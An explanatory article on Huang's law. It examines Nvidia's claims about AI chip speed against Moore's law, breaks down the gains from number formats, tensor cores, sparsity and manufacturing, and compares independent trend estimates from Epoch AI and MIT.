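# Huang's law and trends in the performance and price of AI chips

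## What Huang's law says and how it differs from Moore's law

Huang's law is the claim that the speed of AI chips grows much faster than Moore's law would predict. It is named after Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips. Moore's law is the older observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches a chip computes with) on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's law has no standard wording. In some versions speed doubles every year, and in another it "more than doubles" every two years. The versions also do not all measure the same thing, so whether the law holds depends a good deal on the version.

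### Chips, speed and doubling times

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires applying the same arithmetic to millions of pixels at once. A computer's central processing unit (CPU) is better at running one long series of instructions quickly. GPUs are well suited to training neural networks because training consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and most of the multiplications can run at the same time. Huang's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* gives an early example, in which researchers at Nvidia and Stanford found that 12 GPUs could match the deep-learning performance of 2,000 CPUs.

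A chip's speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. The name of a number format gives its type and its size in bits, so FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point number, FP16 is a 16-bit one, and INT8 is an 8-bit whole number. Using fewer bits lowers precision but usually allows more operations per second, so a chip's speed is hard to interpret without knowing the format.

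People have used the name Huang's law for both the trend in chips' peak performance and the trend in the time a real job takes. Peak performance, the figure listed on specification sheets, is the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Real programs run slower than that because the units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

To compare claims that cover different numbers of years, it helps to turn each into a doubling time:

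doubling time = years × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A 25-fold gain in five years gives a doubling time of 5 × 0.693 / 3.219, or 1.08 years. The formula assumes steady growth, but performance jumps with each new generation of chips, so the choice of the first and last chip can change the result noticeably.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In April 1965, Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, published a four-and-a-half-page article in the trade journal *Electronics* on cramming more components onto chips. Rodney Brooks writes that the trend Moore described became a goal, which guided the silicon industry for fifty years. Moore later settled on a slower pace. *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes the slower version, in which the number of transistors in a chip "will approximately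 double every 24 months".

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not the chip's speed. A manufacturer could use all the extra transistors for storage and leave most programs hardly any faster. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, Moore thought of the law as a matter of economics and never predicted that performance would double every 18 months, though people often quote the law that way. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, on Nvidia's own blog, Merritt also confuses transistor counts with performance, describing Moore's law as an observation that *performance* should double every two years.

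The mistake is understandable, because for about three decades smaller transistors did make faster chips. The reason was Dennard scaling, named after Robert Dennard of IBM, who co-authored a 1974 paper on it. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 0.7 of the old value. Each transistor then takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each also switches in about 0.7 of the time, so the chip's clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The power a switching transistor draws is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), times the voltage squared, times the clock rate, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or roughly half. Twice the transistors at half the power each produce no more heat than before, so customers got more transistors and a faster clock from a chip of the same size.

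Around 2005 the industry could no longer keep lowering the voltage, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leak grows steeply as engineers lower the voltage at which they switch on. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 1, so each transistor draws as much power as its larger predecessor, and twice as many fit in the same space. Chips cannot shed double the heat every generation, so clock speeds stalled. MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) places the end of the efficiency gains in the mid-2000s, and The Chip Letter puts it at about 2006.

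Transistor counts continued to rise, but the speed of a CPU on a single stream of instructions no longer kept up. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO says Moore’s Law is dead and GPUs will replace CPUs*, Huang put annual growth at 50 percent for CPU transistors and only 10 percent for performance, which means doubling times of 1.7 and 7.3 years. Nvidia sells GPUs, so his exact numbers call for some caution, but the direction is not in dispute. The slowdown affected GPUs less because their designers can use extra transistors to add arithmetic units that work in parallel, without needing a faster clock.

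More recently, the transistor count has begun to lag as well. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) plots the number of transistors on CPUs from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The data come from a new database that Koomey's firm built with colleagues at MIT.

### How the claim got its name

Huang had been making the argument for years before anyone called it a law. In a talk at New York University after the 2015 ImageNet image-recognition contest, which became the basis for *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, Huang said that Nvidia had sped up neural network training 50-fold in three years. Huang occasionally called the trend "Hyper Moore's Law", according to APH Networks' *Nvidia’s CEO Declares Moore’s Law Dead*. By May 2017, Nvidia's keynote included a chart showing GPU performance pulling further ahead of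 CPU performance.

The lasting version of the law dates from March 2018, when Huang told Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference (GTC) in San Jose that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. *Power of AI is on display at GPU Technology Conference* (Heney, 2018) quotes him as then describing "a new law going on, a supercharged law". Huang did not name the law, but Tekla Perry did so within days in *IEEE Spectrum*. A short summary of the article was circulating by 2 April. In it, *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, Perry (2018) relayed Huang's view that one should count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as the circuits on a chip.

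*Spectrum* named Huang's law, but Christopher Mims, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, often gets the credit. In his September 2020 column, published while Nvidia was trying to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, Mims wrote "I call it Huang's Law". ETCentric's *With Arm Purchase, Nvidia May Dominate AI Edge Computing* (2020) attributed the name to the *Journal*. The name was more than two years old by then, and *The Advent of Huang's Law* (Ramsundar, 2018) had already used it and cited *Spectrum* as its source. Merritt, writing for Nvidia, correctly credits *Spectrum* with the name and the *Journal* column with making it popular.

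### The versions of the claim

Mims's column stated the law loosely, saying that AI chips "more than double" in performance every two years. It also gave a figure from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, of a 317-fold gain between November 2012 and May 2020 for "an important class of AI calculations". Shine's *Nvidia predicts doubling of AI performance* reported that Dally's December 2020 keynote presented the law as a prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. In 2023 Dally put the gain at 1,000-fold in ten years for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* identifies the two chips behind that claim as the K20X, from the early 2010s, and the H100. At the 2024 conference, Huang shortened the period to eight years by comparing a 2016 chip with one that Nvidia had just announced.

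| Version | What it measures | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, for comparison | Transistors per chip | about 2 |
| Huang's New York University talk: 50-fold in three years | Training of neural networks, with hardware and software gains together | 0.5 |
| Huang, March 2018: 25-fold in five years | Scientific simulations on Nvidia GPUs | 1.08 |
| Mims, September 2020: "more than double" every two years | Performance of AI chips in general | anything under 2 |
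| Dally, in the same column: 317-fold, November 2012 to May 2020 | One class of AI calculations on Nvidia chips | 0.9 |
| Dally, August 2023: 1,000-fold in ten years | Inference on a single GPU | 1.0 |
| Huang, March 2024: 1,000-fold in eight years | Peak speed of a single GPU, with fewer bits per number in the later chips | 0.8 |

Apart from Mims's loose wording, these all come to about a year or less, which makes them look more alike than they are. The original 25-fold figure describes scientific computing, not AI. Huang said in the keynote that GPUs had accelerated "these molecular dynamics simulations", which are programs that track how atoms move. Nvidia's recap of the event includes what appears to be the chart behind the number, and it covers eight scientific programs. Three of them (Amber, LAMMPS and NAMD) simulate molecular dynamics. Others deal with subjects such as particle physics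 and earthquake waves, and none of the eight trains a neural network. The chart shows measured performance, so any improvement in the programs themselves between 2013 and 2018 counts toward the 25.

Huang also misstated the rate of Moore's law. His figure of "ten times in five years" assumes doubling every 18 months (60 months divided by 18 is 3.33, and 2 to the power of 3.33 is about 10). Doubling every two years gives only a 5.7-fold increase, so the error made Nvidia's 25-fold gain look less impressive than it would have against the correct figure. Even with that correction, the comparison is between speed and transistor count.

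Mims's two versions also differ much more than their wording suggests. Doubling every two years from November 2012 to May 2020 would have produced a gain of about 13-fold, but Dally reported a 317-fold gain. A chip series that barely outpaced Moore's law could satisfy the loose version but miss the strict one by a factor of more than twenty. The doubling time implied by the 1,000-fold claim also depends on the period chosen. The Chip Letter spreads the same gain over eleven years, 2012 to 2023, which lengthens the doubling time to 1.1 years.

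Since then Huang has tended to talk about whole computers. In January 2025 he said, "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO says his AI chips are improving faster than Moore’s Law*. eWeek's *Everything Nvidia Just Announced at GTC 2026* (2026) reported that the figure given at the 2026 conference was 40 million times more compute in ten years, which would mean a doubling about every five months. Even by Nvidia's count, no single chip has improved that fast, so most of the increase must come from elsewhere, presumably in large part from connecting many more chips together.

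### The AlexNet example

Huang's 2018 keynote had a second example, from AI, which combines chip, system and software gains in one number. Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a neural network he trained for six days on two GTX 580s, Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. Huang said the same training took 18 minutes on Nvidia's then-latest hardware, "500 times faster", according to BigDATAwire's *Reporter’s Notebook* (2018), which misdates AlexNet to 2013. Six days is 8,640 minutes, so the exact ratio is 480.

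The new machine was a DGX-2, a server with 16 V100 GPUs, eight times as many as Krizhevsky used. The 480-fold speedup is therefore about 60-fold per GPU. The two runs were about five and a half years apart, so the doubling time is 0.6 years for the system and 0.9 years for each GPU. The per-GPU figure is the better measure of how fast chips improve.

Dividing by eight assumes that 16 GPUs do 16 times the work of one, but they do somewhat less. Nvidia trained another image network, ResNet-50, in just under 24 hours on a single V100 and in 108 minutes on a DGX-2. The DGX-2 was about 13 times faster with 16 times the chips, because GPUs that share a job lose time exchanging results. If AlexNet's training was slowed by a similar share, each chip had improved somewhat more than 60-fold.

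The contribution of software is harder to isolate. The DGX-2's peak of 2 quadrillion FLOP/s equals 125 trillion for each V100, roughly 80 times the peak of a GTX 580, though the V100 reaches it only with 16-bit multiplications and the GTX 580's figure is for FP32. On paper, the hardware alone could account for a 60-fold gain, but in practice someone had to write code that used it well. Ramsundar made this point about a similar result, a 22-minute ImageNet run that people were comparing with the original week of training. Ramsundar called this "not a fair comparison" because the faster run used both more hardware and better algorithms, and the original code could not get anywhere near such speeds on the newer machines.

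Huang's example involves retraining the same network, so it excludes gains from better network designs. The Chip Letter notes that OpenAI studied those gains in 2020 and found that the efficiency of training a network to AlexNet's level of performance had doubled every 16 months.

It also leaves out the price. A reader commenting under Perry's summary objected that the DGX-2 was 500 times more expensive than two GTX 580s as well as 500 times faster. That is roughly right, since the server cost $399,000 and the two cards had sold for about $500 each.

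## Where the speed gains come from: number formats, tensor cores, sparsity and manufacturing

Several hardware improvements have made individual AI chips faster, and better transistors are among the smaller ones. The usual breakdown comes from Nvidia's Bill Dally, who split the 1,000-fold gain in inference on a single GPU over ten years into four factors that multiply together. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) attributed about 16-fold to number formats, 12.5-fold to complex instructions, 2.5-fold to manufacturing and 2-fold to sparsity (skipping some multiplications by zero).

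A year later, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over twelve years. It raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3, and added a factor of 2 for the size of the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The table gives the peak speeds from Dally's slides. The number format changes from chip to chip, so the speeds are not directly comparable.

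| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Gain over previous chip | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | | FP32 |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7 | FP32 |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1 | FP16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 | FP16 on the first tensor cores |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1 | INT8 on tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8 | INT8 with sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 or INT8 with sparsity |
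| B200 | 2024 | 20,000 | 5.0 | FP4 with sparsity, two dies |

Better software adds to these gains. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard networks, software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster in two and a half years.

### Fewer bits per number

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then adds up the results. Multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these one-bit products, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. The area and energy of a multiplier therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. For older 45-nanometre chips, Dally lists 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit whole-number multiplication and 0.2 for an 8-bit one, about 16 times less. The 8-bit circuit is also 12 times smaller.

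To multiply floating-point numbers, the circuit multiplies only the significant digits and adds the exponents, which set each number's scale. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and an FP16 number has 11, so the number of one-bit products drops from 576 to 121, a factor of 4.8. The areas on Dally's slides fall by almost the same factor, 4.7. In the talk transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally counted a factor of four for going from 32 bits to 16 and another four for going from 16 to 8, which gives the factor of 16 in the breakdown.

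Moving shorter numbers also takes less energy. Reading 32 bits from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, more than 170 times the energy of an FP32 multiplication, and reading 16 bits takes half as much.

On finished chips, however, halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed rather than quadrupling it. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study by the MIT FutureTech research group, describes this as the general pattern and notes one exception, Nvidia's B300, which is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. The smaller gain makes sense because the wiring and the addition circuits shrink only in proportion to the number of bits.

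By the doubling rule, going from FP32 to FP8 explains a factor of 4 in the 1,000-fold gain, rather than the 16 that Dally counts. The remaining factor of 4 would then come from tensor cores or from the extra silicon that designers gave to low-precision arithmetic, so the share credited to number formats depends partly on how the gains are counted. Dally's own count is also slightly inconsistent. In the 2026 talk he described the step from 8 bits to 4 as another gain of almost 4, but his total for formats only doubles, from 16 to 32.

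Comparing formats on the same chip avoids some of this trouble because the manufacturing process and the die stay the same. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, found that accelerators ran on average about 8 times as fast in FP16 on tensor cores as in ordinary FP32, and about 13 times as fast in INT8. On the H100 the ratios were 15 and 30. Going from FP16 to INT8 on the H100 only doubles the speed, so most of the 15-fold gain from FP32 to FP16 must come from the tensor cores rather than the shorter numbers. Epoch AI also cautioned that shorter formats were only part of the cause, since Nvidia had probably optimized the H100 for them.

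### One instruction, many operations

Before a GPU can do a calculation, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers to work on. Dally estimates that these steps use about 30 picojoules per instruction. The biggest arithmetic instruction on the K20X was the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. In 16-bit form, the arithmetic uses 1.5 picojoules, so the GPU uses 20 times as much energy on preparation as on the calculation.

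The remedy is to make each instruction do more. Nvidia first added an instruction that performs four multiplications and four additions. Then, in 2017, it introduced tensor cores with the V100. The original tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices of FP16 numbers and adds the product to a third matrix. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiply-adds, so one core completes 64 multiply-adds, or 128 operations, per clock cycle.

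| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Preparation (picojoules) | Total per operation (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four-element dot product | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 4×4 matrix multiply-add | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls about 14-fold from the top row to the bottom, close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally credits to complex instructions. Almost all of the saving came from spreading the same 30 picojoules over more arithmetic.

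That also means little overhead is left to remove. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Dally put it at about 11 percent on Nvidia's current GPUs, so eliminating it would make them at most about 12 percent more efficient.

### Skipping multiplications by zero

Many of a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Dally and Song Han showed in 2015 that removing most of a network's connections didn't have to reduce its accuracy. Using this to make GPUs faster took much longer, because the removed connections leave zeros in irregular places and GPUs work best on regular streams of numbers. Dally says he spent the next four or five years on the problem and published several ideas that turned out to be bad.

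The version that worked, which Nvidia introduced with the A100, forces the zeros into a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity. After training a network as usual, engineers take each group of four consecutive weights and set the two closest to zero to exactly zero. They then train the network a little more so that the remaining weights can compensate for the missing ones. Suppose a group starts as 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.7, along with a short code for their positions. When the inputs arrive, the chip uses the code to pick out the first and fourth, and does two multiplications instead of four.

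Sparsity speeds up only networks that have been pruned to fit the required pattern, so Del Sozzo and colleagues leave it out of their main trend for the fastest GPUs. Nvidia's headline figures include it. The H100's headline figure is 4,000 trillion operations per second, but the figure for dense calculations is 2,000 trillion. Using dense performance reduces the 1,000-fold gain to 500-fold and lengthens the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.1 years.

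### Smaller transistors and larger chips

Over the decade of the 1,000-fold claim, Nvidia's chips moved from a "28-nanometre" manufacturing process to a "5-nanometre" one. Dally credits this move with only a 2.5-fold gain in performance per watt, and the longer move to 4 nanometres with a 3-fold gain. He called the process names "a little bit made up", since the number of nanometres fell by a factor of 5.6 while the spacing of the metal wires on a chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three.

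A manufacturer can also make a chip faster by using more silicon. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia's dies had grown close to that limit. For the B200, Nvidia put two dies of the largest possible size in one package and joined them with a link that carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat the pair as one GPU. Some older boards, such as the K80, also had two dies, but the connection between them was much slower. Dally said of the B200 that "we kind of cheated a little bit", and that the 5,000-fold gain is really 2,500-fold.

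Higher power also contributed to the speed gains, though it is missing from the breakdown. Dally puts the twelve-year gain at 5,000-fold for speed and 1,250-fold for efficiency. If efficiency means performance per watt, the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The B200 has two dies, so each must draw about twice as much power as the K20X's single die.

### Taking apart the claim of 1,000-fold in eight years

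Huang's 2024 claim compares 19 trillion FLOP/s for the P100 of 2016, in FP16, with 20,000 trillion for the B200, in FP4 with sparsity. The ratio is 1,053. Going from 16 bits to 4 means halving the bits twice, which accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity accounts for a factor of 2:

1,053 / (4 × 2) ≈ 132

A 132-fold gain in eight years is still very fast, equivalent to doubling about every 1.1 years (8 × 0.693 / 4.88). But the B200 has two dies, so the gain per die is 66-fold, equivalent to doubling every 1.3 years. Much of the gain came in a single step, when tensor cores made the V100 almost six times as fast as the P100.

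Dividing by 4 for the format correctly measures how much the hardware has improved at the same calculation, but it understates the speedup for someone whose model works equally well with 4-bit numbers.

### How well models work in four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values. In FP4 these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a useful range, Nvidia's version of the format, NVFP4, divides numbers into groups of 16 and gives each group an 8-bit scale factor, chosen so that the largest number in the group becomes 6. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so each NVFP4 number takes 4.5 bits. One unusually large value makes the rest of its group less accurate, because it pushes the small values toward zero.

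Running a trained model in a 4-bit format reduces its accuracy only slightly. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two of its language models, compares Nemotron 3.5 Super in NVFP4 and in BF16, a 16-bit format. Both versions solved 52.2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, the 4-bit version scored 75.4 percent and the 16-bit version 76.5. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, from 24.4 percent to 22.1. The 4-bit version scored 1.9 points higher on GDPval, another test of agents, so some of the differences are probably noise.

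Training is harder, since small rounding errors can build up over a long run. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). To keep errors from accumulating, the engineers rounded some numbers up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. For instance, 2.3 becomes 3 30 percent of the time and 2 otherwise. They also mixed numbers together before rounding to spread out the unusually large ones.

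The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for a copy trained in FP8. It did slightly better in mathematics and worse in coding, averaging 56.7 percent compared with 59.5. Its loss, the prediction error that training is meant to reduce, stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended just over 1.5 percent higher.

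The engineers kept about 16 percent of the model's linear layers, where most of the matrix multiplication happens, in BF16, because training broke down when all the linear layers used FP4. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found the same limit with an improved method. Their 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in NVFP4. With the last 15 percent of the layers in BF16, it reached 1 trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2 percent above that of full BF16 training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was below 0.81 percent. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, also found that the ranking of training methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short trial can lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

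Nvidia has since used the format for much longer runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that engineers tried switching the model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. By 20.6 trillion, the loss had improved but task scores had not, so they released the version trained in NVFP4 throughout. For a later model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16 of less than 0.4 percent, which engineers estimated by continuing training in BF16 from three points in the run.

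Keeping some layers in higher precision reduces the speedup. Nvidia lists FP4 matrix multiplication as 4 times as fast as BF16 on its GB200 and 6 times as fast on the GB300. If 15 percent of the work stays in BF16 on a GB200, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.85/4, or 0.36 of the original, a 2.8-fold speedup instead of 4-fold. Actual training speeds up less because other parts of the model, including attention (which relates the words in a text to one another), also stay in higher precision.

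### Hruska's objections and the room for further gains

In 2020 the journalist Joel Hruska argued in *ExtremeTech* that Huang's law did not exist. The Chip Letter quotes three of his reasons: the law depends on Moore's law, people had declared it too early, and the easy gains would run out.

Huang's law has outpaced Moore's law but has also relied on it. Without the factor of 2.5 that Dally attributes to manufacturing, the 1,000-fold gain would still be 400-fold, with a doubling time of 1.2 years. But that factor measures only performance per watt. Smaller transistors also made room for tensor cores and many more arithmetic units, and Nvidia could hardly have fitted as many as an H100 has on a chip made with 2012 technology.

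Hruska pointed out that the trend was at most eight years old. It has continued since then, at least in the headline figures, which rose 16-fold from the A100 in 2020 to the B200 in 2024, equivalent to doubling every year. But a factor of four came from halving the bits per number and doubling the number of dies. The remaining fourfold gain is equivalent to doubling every two years, which is no faster than Moore's law. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that newer chips owe more of their gains to shorter numbers and more silicon.

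Hruska's strongest claim was that the easy gains would run out. Complex instructions can provide almost no further gain. Sparsity can provide another only if networks can work with more than half their weights removed, or if chips can also skip zeros in the data passing through the network. Nvidia can add more dies, but each one increases the cost and power draw.

Dally accepts that the next steps will be harder than going from FP32 to FP16, which he said in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk "was really easy". He still expects several more doublings. In 2024 he estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could together make hardware about ten times more efficient. One of his proposals is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. With four bits, this format also has a worst rounding error of 9 percent, compared with 13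 percent for a similar floating-point format.

An experimental Nvidia chip gives some support to that estimate. It reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. However, the test chip used 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and ran at a very low voltage, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers. A full-size GPU would therefore probably gain much less.

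Del Sozzo and colleagues, however, consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling, and they argue that mixing number formats makes Huang's law show nearly twice the progress they measure. Simple arithmetic supports the first claim. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more would bring them to a single bit. If each halving doubles the speed, those two would make chips four times faster, enough to sustain a yearly doubling for just two years. Dally notes that clever coding can store a value in less than one bit on average, but this mainly saves memory, and a chip may still have to unpack the values before multiplying them.

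## How fast chip performance has grown, measured against Moore's law

Researchers who don't mix number formats, as Nvidia does, still disagree about how fast AI chips improve. Epoch AI finds that speed doubles about every 2.3 years, a little slower than Moore's law, while Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT find that it doubles every 1.43 years in FP16. Both groups take peak performance from manufacturers' specifications and fit trends similarly. They differ mainly in which chips and arithmetic units they count.

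### Fitting a trend

To avoid relying on a single pair of chips, researchers collect many and fit a curve for steady exponential growth:

speed = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the release date, α sets the starting level and β is the growth rate. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln(speed) = ln α + βt. The least-squares method then finds the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The doubling time is ln 2 / β. For example, the FP16 line of Del Sozzo and colleagues rises by 62.3 percent a year, so β is ln 1.623, or 0.484, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.484 = 1.43 years. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, equals growth of 41 percent a year.

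Such a fit describes the models that companies released rather than the chips that people used, because it counts each model once regardless of how many were sold. The MIT dataset, for example, has at least six versions of a single Nvidia GPU, the K40.

### Which chips and which arithmetic units to count

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators from several manufacturers, all commonly used in AI experiments. Because number formats and tensor cores strongly affect speed, the researchers analyzed each combination separately. In FP32 on ordinary arithmetic units, speed doubled every 2.3 years, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 2.6. Speed doubled at the same rate in a second dataset of 1,948 GPUs, most of them rarely used for AI, although the AI chips were faster at any given date.

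The study had tensor-core FP16 speeds for only eight chips and fitted no trend to them. It treated tensor cores as a one-time jump on top of the FP32 trend, worth roughly a factor of ten over ordinary FP32. At the FP32 growth rate, a tenfold gain would take 7.7 years.

Epoch AI's database has since grown to more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI now estimates that 16-bit speed grows 36 percent a year, again doubling every 2.3 years, and finds a similar trend in 32-bit speed. However, the data do not perfectly separate speeds with and without tensor cores. The ordinary FP16 series lists the H100's speed without tensor cores, 130 trillion FLOP/s, but the B200's speed with them, 2,200 trillion FLOP/s. Entries like the B200's raise the measured growth rate.

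Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for datacenters between 2007 and 2025. They used the speed of tensor cores for chips that had them and of ordinary units for older chips. Before 2016, Nvidia's GPUs could only emulate FP16 in software, so the researchers used FP32 speeds for those years. Dense FP16 performance doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 every 1.67. With structured sparsity, the doubling times fall to 1.27 and 1.46 years.

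The FP16 performance of each year's fastest GPU doubled every 1.32 years. That is slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

The MIT group argues for pooling the two kinds of unit because they share limited space on the chip. A designer can remove ordinary units to make room for tensor cores, and a trend based only on ordinary units will make this look like slow progress. The group chose Nvidia's datacenter GPUs because they dominate AI work, whereas a broad sample gives equal weight to chips that few people use.

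Sampling only Nvidia chips probably doesn't explain the high growth rate, because AMD's chips improved more quickly. In 2017 Nvidia's best datacenter GPU was 5.1 times as fast in FP16 as AMD's, but by 2025 AMD's was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's. The sample does leave out a substantial share of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Nvidia supplied just over 66 percent of the capacity in use by late 2025.

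A bigger problem is that the MIT group counts TF32 as FP32. Nvidia's tensor cores use TF32 in their 32-bit mode, but the format has only 19 bits, and Epoch AI lists it separately. Part of the FP32 growth that the MIT group reports therefore comes from shorter numbers. This is a milder case of the mixing of number formats that the group criticizes in Huang's law.

Epoch AI's November overview estimates that "raw machine learning performance" per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, or one doubling every 1.5 years, which is close to the MIT result. That figure presumably includes the switch to tensor cores.

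### Two doubling times from the same pair of chips

A new calculation comparing the Tesla C870, the oldest GPU in the MIT data, with Blackwell Ultra, the newest, shows how much the choice of unit matters. Neither group published this calculation.

| Measure | C870, 2007 (trillion FLOP/s) | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 (trillion FLOP/s) | Gain | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 on ordinary units | 0.35 | 80 | 229-fold | 2.3 |
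| Dense FP16, on tensor cores in 2025 | 0.35 (FP32) | 2,250 | 6,429-fold | 1.4 |
| Moore's law, for comparison | | | 512-fold | 2.0 |

Epoch AI lists Blackwell Ultra at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, where the MIT group gives 2,250, but the doubling time rounds to 1.4 years with either figure. The improvement between the two chips is less than Moore's law predicts by one measure and more than twelve times the prediction by the other.

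Growth slowed partway through those 18 years. Ordinary FP32 speed doubled every 1.8 years up to the P100 of 2016, which reached about 11 trillion FLOP/s, and every 3.1 years afterwards. It has changed little across Nvidia's recent flagships, from 67 trillion on the H100 to 62 trillion on the B200 and 80 trillion on Blackwell Ultra. Nvidia had put its effort into tensor cores instead, as the MIT group's argument would suggest. It had not run into a physical limit, since AMD's MI300X had already reached 160 trillion in 2023.

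The 1.43-year figure has a different weakness. It spreads the one-time jump from tensor cores over the whole period. Blackwell Ultra is 18 times as fast as the 2017 V100, so performance has doubled every 1.9 years since tensor cores arrived, only slightly faster than Moore's law. Blackwell Ultra also has two dies, and the gain per die is ninefold, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

A trend line can fit the data well even when growth includes a sudden jump. New FP16 hardware and tensor cores raised FP16 speed about tenfold within a couple of years, yet the MIT group's line still explains 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of FP16 speed among each year's fastest GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because much of it came from short-term measures such as adding dies.

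### Double precision and memory

Other parts of the chip have improved more slowly than low-precision arithmetic.

| Quantity | Del Sozzo and colleagues, all 102 GPUs: doubling time (years) | Same study, fastest GPU of each year (years) | Epoch AI, 2023 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 speed | 2.05 to 3.79 | 2.0 | |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 | 4 |
| Power draw | 15 | 8.45 | |

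FP64, or double precision, matters mainly for scientific computing, the subject of Huang's original 25-fold claim. The range in the table reflects two groups of GPUs, those with many FP64 units and those with few. FP64 speed on Nvidia's top chips has fallen since it peaked at 67 trillion FLOP/s with the H100 generation. By 2025, AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's.

Memory improved faster after 2016, when Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor. The first GPUs with HBM had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier ones. Even so, between the C870 and Blackwell Ultra, bandwidth rose only 100-fold, from 77 to 7,700 gigabytes per second, while peak FP16 speed rose more than 6,000-fold.

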